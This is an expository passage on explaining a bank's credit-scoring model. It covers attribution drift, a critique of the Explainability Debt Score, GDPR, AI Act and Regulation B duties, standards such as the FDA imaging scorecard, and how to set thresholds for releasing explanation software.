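Explanations can change even if the model and the applicant stay the same. With the practice model's slope of −0.6 and an average debt ratio of 0.35, a ratio of 0.55 contributed −0.6 × 0.20 = −0.12. If people borrow more and the average rises to 0.40, the same ratio contributes only −0.6 × 0.15 = −0.09. If the missed payment still contributes −0.09, the two are tied and debt is no longer the main reason.

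The bank could prevent this by keeping the old reference group, but it would then compare new applicants with people who applied years ago. Either choice is defensible as long as the bank records which one it made.

A retrained model may rely more on income and less on the debt ratio while returning nearly the same scores. To check for this, the bank could explain both versions' scores on a fixed set of old applications and count how often the main reason changes. It would also have to retrain an explainer such as FastSHAP. Otherwise the explainer would keep describing the old model, and its explanations would look as convincing as before.

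Attributions can also warn that something has changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares how attributions are distributed on new and old data. The comparison doesn't need labels, so it suits lenders, who learn about defaults late. Data scientists had asked Bhatt and colleagues for something similar because they could measure how far each input had drifted but couldn't easily tell which drifting inputs mattered to the model. However, this method uses attributions to monitor the model and assumes that they are correct.

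*RISED* checks explanations by measuring how often a patient's most important feature is among the three most important features overall. It presents this as a test of consistency, not faithfulness. A patient with a rare but real cause would lower the score even if the explanation was correct.

### The Explainability Debt Score

*TRACE*, whose only author is Harish Kant Pathak, proposes counting the decisions for which a live system has no good explanation. Each explanation gets a quality score:

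$$Q = 0.5\,\mathrm{EC} + 0.3\,\mathrm{CMC} + 0.2\,\mathrm{TS}$$

Explanation confidence (EC) is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight strongest SHAP features account for. Cross-method consistency (CMC) is Kendall's correlation between the SHAP and LIME rankings. Temporal stability (TS) measures how similar the SHAP values of comparable cases remain from week to week. The Explainability Debt Score is the share of sampled decisions whose best explanation scores below 0.75 for quality.

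The three-input loan model has fewer than eight features, so its EC would always be 1. Suppose TS is also 1 and LIME returns the ranking whose correlation with the bank's list was −0.33. Then $Q = 0.5 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the refusal counts as unexplained, even if SHAP was right and LIME was wrong. None of the components tests faithfulness directly, so two methods that made the same mistake every week could score 1.

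Pathak applied the debt score to a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. The system's accuracy stayed at about 98%, but its debt score rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.23 a year later, on the day of an audit. For transactions above $10,000, the riskiest category, the score was 0.62.

Breaking the figure down like this is the best idea in the paper. Large transactions made up 12% of the volume. If 62% of them and 23% of all transactions lacked a good explanation, then about 18% of the rest did too. A manager who saw only the total might have tried to improve every explanation slightly, when the large transactions needed attention first.

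The details of the case hold up less well. Pathak attributes 0.18 of the 0.23 to large transactions, but these make up 12% of the volume, so they would contribute only 0.12 even if every explanation for them failed. At a failure rate of 62%, they contribute 0.07.

Pathak's sampling may explain part of the discrepancy. Each week he took 500 decisions and deliberately chose 40% of them from large transactions. Counting those among the other 60%, large transactions would make up about 47% of the sample. The paper describes no correction for this. Without one, large transactions could account for 0.18 of the 0.23, but the true share for the whole system would be about 0.13. The 0.62 would then have to come from the stricter quality threshold of 0.90 that Pathak sets for large transactions, which would make it hard to compare with the overall figure.

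His forecast is also inconsistent. Pathak reports that by week 26 a straight-line forecast, rising by 0.008 a week, put the score at the limit of 0.25 in week 50. That line would have started at 0.25 − 50 × 0.008 = −0.15, and a share cannot be negative. Even if he meant it to fit only recent weeks, it gives 0.06 for week 26, when the published score was 0.17. The published scores rise by only about 0.0024 a week, which would take them to 0.25 around week 60. The score was still 0.23 on the day of the audit, so there was no breach by then to predict.

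Pathak's account of the monitoring is also inconsistent. He writes both that nobody was measuring the decline and that his measurements ran from launch, with an alert in week 26 and a response by week 42. If the second version is right, the monitoring worked and the audit still found the problem. He also reports using TreeSHAP on part of a neural network that contains no trees, and he gets the start date of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems wrong. The evidence comes from one author and one system, and nobody else has yet shown that the score predicts anything an auditor would find.

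The bank could keep the breakdown and replace the formula. For a weekly sample of decisions, it could check whether a second run gives the same main reason, whether the contributions add up, and whether resetting the main input moves the score in the stated direction. It would count failures separately for large loans, refusals and applicants close to the 0.50 threshold, then weight each group by its actual share of applications to get an overall failure rate. Small weekly changes could easily be due to chance, because a failure rate of 23% in a simple random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

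## What laws and supervisors require of an explanation

The bank's list of reasons can be correct, fast and closely monitored and still not meet the bank's legal duties, because an explanation that satisfies one party may be of no use to another. The bank must give reasons to an applicant it refuses, and it must give its supervisor evidence that it has the model under control. The company that built the model must give the bank instructions for reading the model's output.

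### A right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are made by software alone and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

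Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties itself. According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the right exists, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued the same year that courts should ignore the recital, which would leave only a right to be told how the system works in general.

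In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the law requires of an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

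A second Austrian court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. He listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, it may be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the real profile differed from the one the company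 described to her, it must also explain the difference.

A company that objects on trade-secret grounds must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but the judgment sets no test for it and gives CK no right to the material she would need to check the explanation herself. She had reason to be suspicious because her good profile contradicted the refusal. An applicant who receives a clear and consistent but false explanation would have no such warning. A data protection authority is better placed to check, since it can demand all the information it needs for its tasks. Enforcement can be slow, as more than five years passed between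 the Austrian ruling and the Court's answer.

All of this applies only if the software made the decision alone. The Court read this condition broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an automated credit score itself counts as the decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation even when someone else refused the contract.

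The invented bank calculates its own scores, and its loan officers can override them. If the officers nearly always confirm the score, a court might well treat the refusals as automated. If an officer really reconsiders each file, the decision would improve, but Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't apply, and the applicant would lose her clearest basis for demanding an explanation. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive should close part of this gap for ordinary consumer loans. Its rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, let borrowers demand a clear explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

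### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act imposes three separate duties that are relevant here. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The 2021 draft, which Chung and colleagues quote, said "users" where the final text says "deployers". Under both wordings, the provider owes this explanation to the bank, not the applicant. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the system's output. A vendor that delivered the score of 0.42 with no guidance on what it measures or when it is unreliable would clearly fall short.

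Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. An interface that let loan officers see the score but not depart from it would fail this requirement. An explanation panel that made officers follow the model more often when it was wrong, as in the invented test of the bank's officers, would arguably fail too, even if every number in the panel was correct. A bank that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

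Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if a person, such as a loan officer, was involved in the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

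Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the Act. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

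The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It is doubtful that applicants can use Article 86 yet, because the Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which covers older systems. Under the new wording, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that went into service before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. For credit models that date is 2 December 2027, so every model in use today predates it. Read literally, the rule suspends Article 86 for all of them, and could do so indefinitely for a model that never changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender could also point out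 that Article 6, which classifies the listed uses as "high-risk", has been postponed too.

On the other side, the recital on older systems is about sparing further units of an existing product from new requirements and certification, which has little to do with explaining a refusal to an applicant. The legislators also didn't name Article 86 among the postponed provisions. A cautious bank would answer such requests now, but an applicant shouldn't assume that a court would force it to. After 2027, a lot may depend on whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change of design.

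### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have a narrower and much older duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires creditors to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. According to the wording Chung and colleagues quote, the statement must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A creditor cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. It would therefore be unlawful to give "Your score was 0.42 and we require 0.50" as the only reason, even if the statement were true.

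The official interpretations of Regulation B describe two acceptable ways of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. The creditor can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Other methods are allowed if they give substantially similar results. The first comparison resembles a SHAP list measured against the average applicant, so feature attribution suits this rule quite well.

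However, the choice of comparison can change which reason ranks first, just as a drifting average could in the practice model. If the applicants who only just passed had an average debt ratio of 0.45, the applicant's ratio of 0.55 would contribute −0.6 × 0.10 = −0.06 instead of −0.12. If the missed payment still contributed −0.09, it would become the main reason. A letter that names both factors avoids this problem. But in a model with twenty inputs, the comparison could determine which reasons appear in the letter, since listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the official interpretations.

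The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these rules to complex algorithms. The bureau said lenders could not use a model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons, or tick the nearest item on a sample form if it didn't reflect the real reason. The circulars explain the regulation but don't create the duty, so if the bureau withdrew both, lenders would still have to give specific principal reasons and would lose only some guidance on how the bureau interprets that requirement.

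### What bank supervisors expect

A bank supervisor cares less about one refusal than about whether the bank understands and controls its model. The bank's duty to do so comes from guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the pattern for this guidance in 2011, when they told banks to document their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and monitor them in use.

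The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, observes in a 2025 paper that guidelines of this type rarely mention explainability, although a bank can hardly document or validate a model it cannot explain. The paper also warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. One of its suggestions is to accept a less explainable model where it performs better, provided the bank adds safeguards, with tighter limits on models that help set a bank's capital requirements.

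The loan model's validation file should fail if it contains several hundred plausible SHAP lists but no test of the software that produced them. To pass, it would need results from the practice model and from repeated runs, along with evidence about the model as a whole. Even if a supervisor accepted an opaque model on this evidence, the bank would still have its duties to applicants, because those come from separate laws.

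### One refusal, three explanations

The bank can describe its refusal with an attribution list (−0.12, −0.09 and +0.03), a counterfactual, or a global summary of how the model treats debt, missed payments and income. The table applies the wording of each rule to the example, but a court could interpret the rules differently.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Attribution list | Counterfactual | Global summary |
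|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | company to person | helps, if put in plain words | probably enough, with the data used | not enough alone |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | provider to deployer | helps, with guidance on reading it | helps a little | needed |
| AI Act, Art. 14 | provider and deployer, for overseeing staff | helps, if staff can check it | helps in close cases | useful for training |
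| AI Act, Art. 86 | deployer to person | covers the score only | covers the score only | covers part of the system's role |
| Regulation B | creditor to applicant | enough, as specific reasons | can name the wrong reason | not enough |
| Model-risk guidance | bank to supervisor | useful in samples | useful in samples | needed, with validation |

Chung and colleagues sort the duties similarly. They read Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must say when it collects data, as calling for a global explanation in advance. They think Articles 15 and 22 and the American credit law probably call for a local explanation afterwards. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment mostly supports this reading, because "equal weighting" was a global statement that did not explain CK's result.

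Attribution lists can mislead applicants when a bank uses them to explain what would have changed the result. The model still refused the applicant when the software reset only her missed payment, although that input's −0.09 looks large enough to explain the refusal. If the bank had given the missed payment as the only reason in its letter, it would have misinformed her about the kind of variation the Court had in mind.

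Counterfactuals have the opposite weakness under Regulation B. Her income counted in her favour, at +0.03, but a much higher income might still have lifted her score above 0.50. "With a higher income you would have been approved" could then be true of the model, but "insufficient income" would be a poor choice of principal reason.

A combined letter could avoid both problems. It could say that the bank used her debt ratio, payment record and income, and that the debt ratio lowered her score the most, followed by the missed payment. It could add that with an average debt ratio and nothing else changed, she would have scored 0.53 and received the loan. If the missed payment was a clerical error, the letter would also show her what to correct, and the GDPR lets her demand that correction. For Article 86, the bank would have to add whether an officer reviewed the file and how much weight the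 officer gave the score.

### Six criteria for matching a method to a legal role

A bank with dozens of explanation methods to choose from might prefer a general procedure to this case-by-case reasoning. In *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*, Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025) propose one based on the AI Act. They condense 17 properties from earlier research into six desiderata. Two are faithfulness and robustness (roughly the same as stability). The other four are:

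- Intuitiveness: lay people can understand the explanation.
- Verifiability: an expert can compare it with what is already known in the field.
- Actionability: it suggests what could change the outcome or the model.
- Scalability: computing it remains practical for larger models.

The user chooses properties from the list according to the kind of impact the system has and the reader's role and main purpose. Faithfulness is compulsory for every reader. Loans fall under access to rights or resources, which calls for verifiability and actionability. Someone subject to a decision wants to know how to change it, so she needs intuitiveness and actionability. A deployer that compares decisions with its own expertise needs robustness and verifiability. An auditor checking compliance needs verifiability and scalability, while a provider improving the model needs actionability and scalability.

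For the loan model, combining the two sides selects faithfulness, verifiability and actionability for every reader, plus one more criterion each: intuitiveness for the applicant, robustness for the bank, and scalability for both the auditor and the provider. The procedure therefore gives the same advice to an auditor looking for violations and a provider tuning the model, although they would want quite different explanations.

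The applicant's set does not include robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the law. If she asked twice and received two different main reasons for the same refusal, she could fairly doubt that either described what the bank did. Němeček and colleagues also drop two of the 17 properties that matter legally. One is whether people can object, which they leave out on the grounds that it concerns the whole system, but the main purpose of the explanation under the GDPR is to let people contest the decision. The other is whether the explanation comes in a form that can be stored. Their reason is that a computer can save anything, but a bank may not have saved its explanations even though it could.

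The procedure also leaves out the hardest step, which is rating methods on the properties it tells the bank to look for. A later version, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, uses the example of software that watches students for cheating. It calls counterfactuals faithful, verifiable and highly interpretable, but offers no test. More usefully, it suggests that a developer could settle the desiderata first and then choose a model that suits the explanation. For a lender with a dozen inputs, that may mean choosing a readable model.

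### Whether the law can rest on current methods

Lawmakers wrote most of these duties without saying how anyone should check an explanation. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that the documents often rest on coarse notions of what an explanation is. They suggest this is partly because researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation valid. They worry that companies which choose their own explanations can use this freedom to look responsible without being so.

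Chung and colleagues warn that requiring explanations could become a "box-ticking" exercise. In their account, a law requires explanations but doesn't define them, so companies install whatever software is on sale. Explanations that match people's expectations win approval, which makes the companies falsely confident. The public then trusts the system more because the company has supplied the explanation the law requires.

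They support this with five ways explanations fail. Explanations can change with small disturbances, be deliberately manipulated, cover too little of the model, go out of date, or lead people to assume that the model reasons as they do. To illustrate the first, they made three versions of a picture of a handwritten 3 by adding slight noise. A simple network recognised all three with high confidence, but LIME's explanations differed substantially. They also describe a commercial monitoring product whose maker advertised "in-depth explainability". According to its technical reference, the product ran LIME, but the documentation did not cover LIME's drawbacks.

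The technical part of this argument agrees with the tests of faithfulness and stability described earlier. The evidence on users is thinner. In one cited study, fraud analysts' decisions became substantially less accurate with LIME, SHAP and a third method, but Haag's pooled experiments found a very small average benefit. The evidence about the market is a handful of products, two of which are named.

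Their legal argument is also dated, because the European Commission has since withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive. They argued that explainability would become a requirement in practice for all AI models in Europe, and that the directive was potentially the strongest source of that requirement because companies would want explanations to defend themselves in court.

The usual reply is that the law requires less than the critics suppose. Chung and colleagues object that only the full model can describe everything a neural network does, but the Court of Justice has ruled out the full algorithm as an explanation because a person cannot use it to contest anything. She needs a reason she can understand and challenge. Some of these reasons don't depend on a disputed method. For example, to state that an average debt ratio would have produced a score of 0.53, the bank only has to run its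 model once more, and a supervisor with access to the model can repeat the run.

This reply works better for Europe than for the United States. The American rule requires "principal reasons", which imply a ranking, and explanation methods disagree most about rankings. Chung and colleagues nevertheless praise the rule as effective and practicable, because it covers a narrow activity and excludes models whose main factors nobody can isolate. But SHAP will produce a ranking for any model, so a lender can always claim to have isolated the main factors.

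The bank can also choose which of several true counterfactuals to send in its reply. If the bank always mentioned debt and never a feature that might suggest discrimination, each letter would be accurate, but the letters together would still mislead. Nannini and colleagues recommend that regulators hold the providers of explanations accountable for them. In the loan example, someone at the bank would have to answer for the choice of counterfactuals as well as their accuracy.

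The box-ticking objection is therefore strongest against a bank that treats the existence of a list as proof of compliance, and much weaker against the duties themselves. A court can already find an explanation too vague, too technical or inconsistent with the result, as the Austrian courts did with Dun & Bradstreet's, without deciding which faithfulness metric is best. A false explanation that is clear and fits the result is much harder to detect, and the authority needs access to the model to do so.

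## Standards, documentation and the decision to release

Laws on explanations use words such as "clear", "meaningful" and "specific". Before a bank puts its explanation software into service, a reviewer has to interpret these words and decide whether to release it. She can do this only if someone has written down who the explanation is for, which test applies, what result counts as a pass, who is responsible for the decision and where the evidence is.

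The table shows one such entry, with invented numbers, for the AI Act's requirement that staff overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly.

| Item | Entry in the bank's file |
|---|---|
| Purpose and audience | Loan officers use the list of reasons to decide whether to override a refusal |
| Test | Explain 300 recent refusals twice and compare the main reasons |
| Threshold | The main reason is the same both times in all 300 |
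| Owner | The head of credit risk, who can delay the release |
| Record | Both sets of results, with the versions of the model and the explanation software |

If the main reason changes in even one file, the reviewer can refuse the release. A claim that the explanations are "robust" would not have given her grounds to do so. The entry covers only one property, so the bank needs separate entries for faithfulness and for the officers' decisions.

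### What the standards bodies ask for

At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers understand the explanations.
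- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principle called "explanation" is easy to meet because it sets no standard of quality. A bank could satisfy it even with a list of false reasons for its decision. The principle of explanation accuracy rules that out, but in 2021 researchers were still developing metrics for it. Phillips and colleagues wanted to keep those metrics flexible, since a short explanation for a layperson leaves out details an expert would need. They also describe the measurement of meaningfulness as ongoing work.

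Knowledge limits are easier to turn into a check. For example, the bank could block the score for any applicant whose income is higher than any in its training records. It would still have to decide for itself how much confidence is enough. The principles are therefore mostly vocabulary, although they can help a reviewer notice that the file contains nothing on explanation accuracy.

ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in September 2025. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. BSI's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* gives its scope as describing methods for meeting different groups' explainability objectives and advising on when each applies. Such advice could help the bank choose a method for a given purpose and audience. But the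 scope does not mention pass marks, so a vendor's claim to follow the specification would not by itself show that the explanations are faithful.

Standards have more legal weight in the EU. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. If a standard contained only a weak test of explanations, companies across Europe could rely on it to show compliance.

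The AI Act gives the people writing these standards little guidance. Article 13 requires providers to state how accurate a system is and which metrics they used, but it has no equivalent requirement for the accuracy of explanations. A bank that releases its explanations before the standards are complete has to choose its own tests, and may have to redo some of them later.

### A scorecard for medical images

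Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a more specific template in *Evaluating Explainability*. It is a scorecard to accompany AI products that explain their readings of medical images. The journal version (2026) carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy, so a developer cannot treat a good scorecard as a step towards approval.

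In the descriptive half of the card, the developer identifies the explanation method and its software, the audience, the task and the model. The developer also lists known limitations and failures and describes how the validation was designed. The 2026 version sensibly adds the software's version number, since an update can change the explanations even when the model stays the same, as happened with TreeSHAP.

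The other half covers four criteria. Lago and colleagues use "fidelity" for faithfulness and "consistency" for stability.

| Criterion | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether small changes to the image leave the explanation similar | compare heatmaps before and after noise, rotation or a lower X-ray dose |
| Plausibility | whether the explanation matches expert knowledge | compare the highlighted region with the lesion's true location |
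| Fidelity | whether the explanation matches what the model computes | scramble the model's weights, or remove the highlighted region |
| Usefulness | whether clinicians work better or faster | have them do the task with and without the explanation |

The paper measures how far two regions overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two squares of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, would score 1/3. To compare whole heatmaps, the paper also uses the average squared difference between pixels and an index of structural similarity.

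They tried three of the criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose, which would be unethical with patients. They had trained the detection model on lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts, where it separated images with and without lesions perfectly. For the test they used 5 mm lesions so that the model would make some mistakes.

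The paper compares two explanation methods. Eigen CAM computes the main patterns in the network's internal activity. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the prediction.

On consistency, the similarity scores fluctuated notably when the dose or the rotation changed, although the model's accuracy remained stable. This is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it seems, because one of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is not a small change. Accuracy across 150 images can also stay the same while the model's answers to individual images change, and then the heatmaps should change too.

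Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM on plausibility, since its heatmaps matched the true locations of the lesions more closely. It also did better on fidelity. Masking the region that Ablation CAM highlighted most strongly made the model less accurate, but masking Eigen CAM's did not, which suggests that the model's predictions did not depend on what Eigen CAM had highlighted.

One illustration of fidelity is puzzling, however. Removing the highlighted region changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction the same, and the article presents this as an example of higher fidelity. Under the deletion test it recommends elsewhere, an unchanged prediction would normally count against the heatmap.

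Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, as no clinicians took part. They report the scores only in plots, which makes it hard for another team to compare its own results. They also set no pass marks, and say that developers must define and justify thresholds separately for each application. A reviewer could conclude from the comparison that Ablation CAM was better than Eigen CAM for this model, but not that either was good enough to release.

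The order of the criteria is also open to question. An explanation method has to pass consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians spend time on it. But the authors also describe a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image, much as the horse classifier relied on a watermark. A heatmap that correctly exposed this flaw could fail on plausibility before anyone tested its fidelity, and the developers might discard the explanation method when they should have fixed the model.

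It would be better to test fidelity before plausibility. The change would take almost no extra work, because both tests run on stored images without clinicians. If a heatmap then proved faithful but implausible, the reviewer would have a reason to hold back the model.

### How much evidence, and when

A research prototype needs less evidence than a tool that influences cancer treatment. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) propose guidance graded by risk for AI that reads digital images of tissue slides. They point out that the FDA's rules and Europe's CE marking do not specify how much evidence about explanations is enough.

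For low-risk uses, such as pre-screening slides, they think looking at the heatmaps may be enough. For moderate-risk uses, they want numerical attributions with faithfulness metrics. For high-risk uses, developers should use several explanation methods and test whether the explanations hold up across hospitals.

They also think the choice of method depends on whether a team is doing exploratory research, applying for approval or putting a tool into clinical use. They consider heatmaps valuable for exploration and debugging but insufficient for approval or clinical use. To verify a model's reasoning, a team would have to show that hiding the highlighted region changes the prediction, that the model responds to features pathologists recognise, and that explanations stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and stains. Only a few of the studies they surveyed tested all three.

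This progression makes sense for exploratory research because no patient depends on the result. Some explanation methods take hours per slide, so a team that had to verify every early idea would make little progress. But a false heatmap can mislead even developers, who might conclude that the model ignores pen marks on the slides when it relies on them.

Once pathologists see the heatmaps while working on real cases, a false heatmap can affect a patient. Faithfulness testing should therefore come before a clinical pilot, even a small one. Otherwise the hospital may also waste the pilot. If the heatmaps later fail the test and the developers replace the explanation method, the pathologists' opinions of the old heatmaps no longer matter.

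A basic test of the heatmaps usually costs less than a pathologist's time, so it makes sense to run one before the pilot, even though the test would be unnecessary if pathologists never looked at the heatmaps. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends deletion curves with only five to ten steps for X-ray and CT applications that need rapid results. Ten steps on 100 stored images would take about 1,000 extra runs of the model. Tissue slides are much larger, but a hospital could start with a few dozen of them.

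Pre-screening is also a debatable example of a low-risk use. A mistake mostly causes delay if the software only changes the order in which pathologists see slides, but it could hide a cancer if the software removes slides from the queue. Reviewers would have to grade the risk of each particular use rather than of pre-screening in general.

Some experts doubt that explanations should be a condition of release. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. For AI-based biomarkers, the panel treated performance and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. The reasoning is that a tool proven in clinical trials may not need an explanation for every prediction. This is a good reason to let a hospital use such a tool without heatmaps, but it doesn't justify showing clinicians untested ones.

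### When the metric becomes the target

Seth and Sankarapu want researchers, companies and regulators to agree on standard metrics that companies could use to demonstrate compliance and auditors to judge explanations. They argue that any explanation is currently acceptable because nothing quantifies its quality. Their position paper includes no experiments and does not propose a metric that meets its own requirements.

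The main objection to governing by metrics is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Seth and Sankarapu warn that companies can adjust a metric's settings until they get the result they want, tune explanations to score well without reflecting the model, or choose inputs that make explanations look robust. Researchers have already trained models to do well on the insertion and deletion metrics, though not to deceive anyone.

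Suppose an explanation method that should fail has a 10% chance of passing under any one combination of settings. A team that tries ten combinations has a $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$ chance of at least one pass if the results are independent. In practice the results would be correlated, so the chance would probably be lower, but the team could still report only the passes.

Seth and Sankarapu propose making metrics "tamper-proof", meaning that nobody can manipulate the results through the settings. This is probably unrealistic because someone has to choose some of the settings, such as the replacement value in a deletion test. The bank could more realistically fix the settings in writing before the test and have people outside the development team run it.

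One objection is that no metric suits every field, since medical imaging and financial auditing need different things from an explanation. One proposed compromise combines core benchmarks for properties such as fidelity and robustness with extra metrics for each field and expert judgement. This addresses the differences between fields but does less about manipulation, because explanations that match experts' beliefs can mislead them too.

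Some tests are harder to game than others. The bank could write several practice models and keep their formulas secret from the software vendor. To pass, the software would have to recover the correct contributions, which is what the bank wants it to do. The vendor could much more easily tune its software to a published deletion benchmark with known images and settings.

Using metrics as minimums also helps. If the bank gave its contract to the vendor with the best faithfulness score, every vendor would have a reason to keep tuning for it. With a minimum, only vendors close to the threshold would have much to gain from tuning. The objection is therefore a good argument against rankings and reliance on a single number, but a weaker one against basic tests, without which the reviewer could only judge whether the explanations looked convincing.

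### Who sets the threshold and what reopens the decision

The bank's file requires no changed reasons in 300 refusals, a threshold whose effect depends on the sample size. If the main reason changes in 1% of refusals, the software has only a 5% chance of passing ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$), but even software with a rate of 0.2% would pass only 55% of the time.

A larger test would better distinguish software that changes its main reason in 1% of cases from software that does so in 0.2%. If the bank explained each of 1,000 refusals twice and allowed up to four changes, the first would pass about 3% of the time and the second about 95%. For a bank that refuses 2,000 applications a day, these rates mean about 20 and 4 unstable main reasons a day. Deciding whether four is acceptable requires a judgement about how an arbitrary reason affects an applicant, which statistics alone cannot provide.

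The developers should not make that judgement alone, because they have an interest in the release and may already know which threshold their software can pass. A regulator would also struggle to choose a single threshold for all developers. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that the fidelity of explanation methods varies with the model's architecture, the type of image and the complexity of the task.

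It would be sensible for standards bodies to define the tests and how to report them, and for the organisation that uses the explanations to set the thresholds. In the bank, the head of credit risk would propose and justify a threshold before anyone saw the results. Validators who do not report to her would run the test and could block the release. The supervisor could then challenge a threshold that was too lenient. Without that outside check, the bank could choose thresholds that its software already meets.

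Thresholds should be stricter where an error does more harm. A framework for AI in drug regulation, summarised by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), defines a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The framework concerns model outputs, but the idea also works for explanations. A loan officer can compare the list with the rest of the file, but an applicant may have only the letter, so the reasons in the letter should meet a higher standard.

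A release decision also needs conditions for reopening it. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in clinical use (Faegre Drinker, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Metrics and Methods for Evaluating Performance*, 2025). The topics included monitoring that triggers further assessment when performance gets worse (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

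Triggers based on a model's performance are not enough for explanations, because retraining can change the reasons without changing the accuracy. The bank therefore needs separate triggers, such as these:

| Event | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | the tests of faithfulness and stability, and a comparison of main reasons on old files |
| The explanation software changes | the practice models, and a sample of old refusals under both versions |
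| The bank updates the average used for comparison | a count of refusals whose main reason changes |
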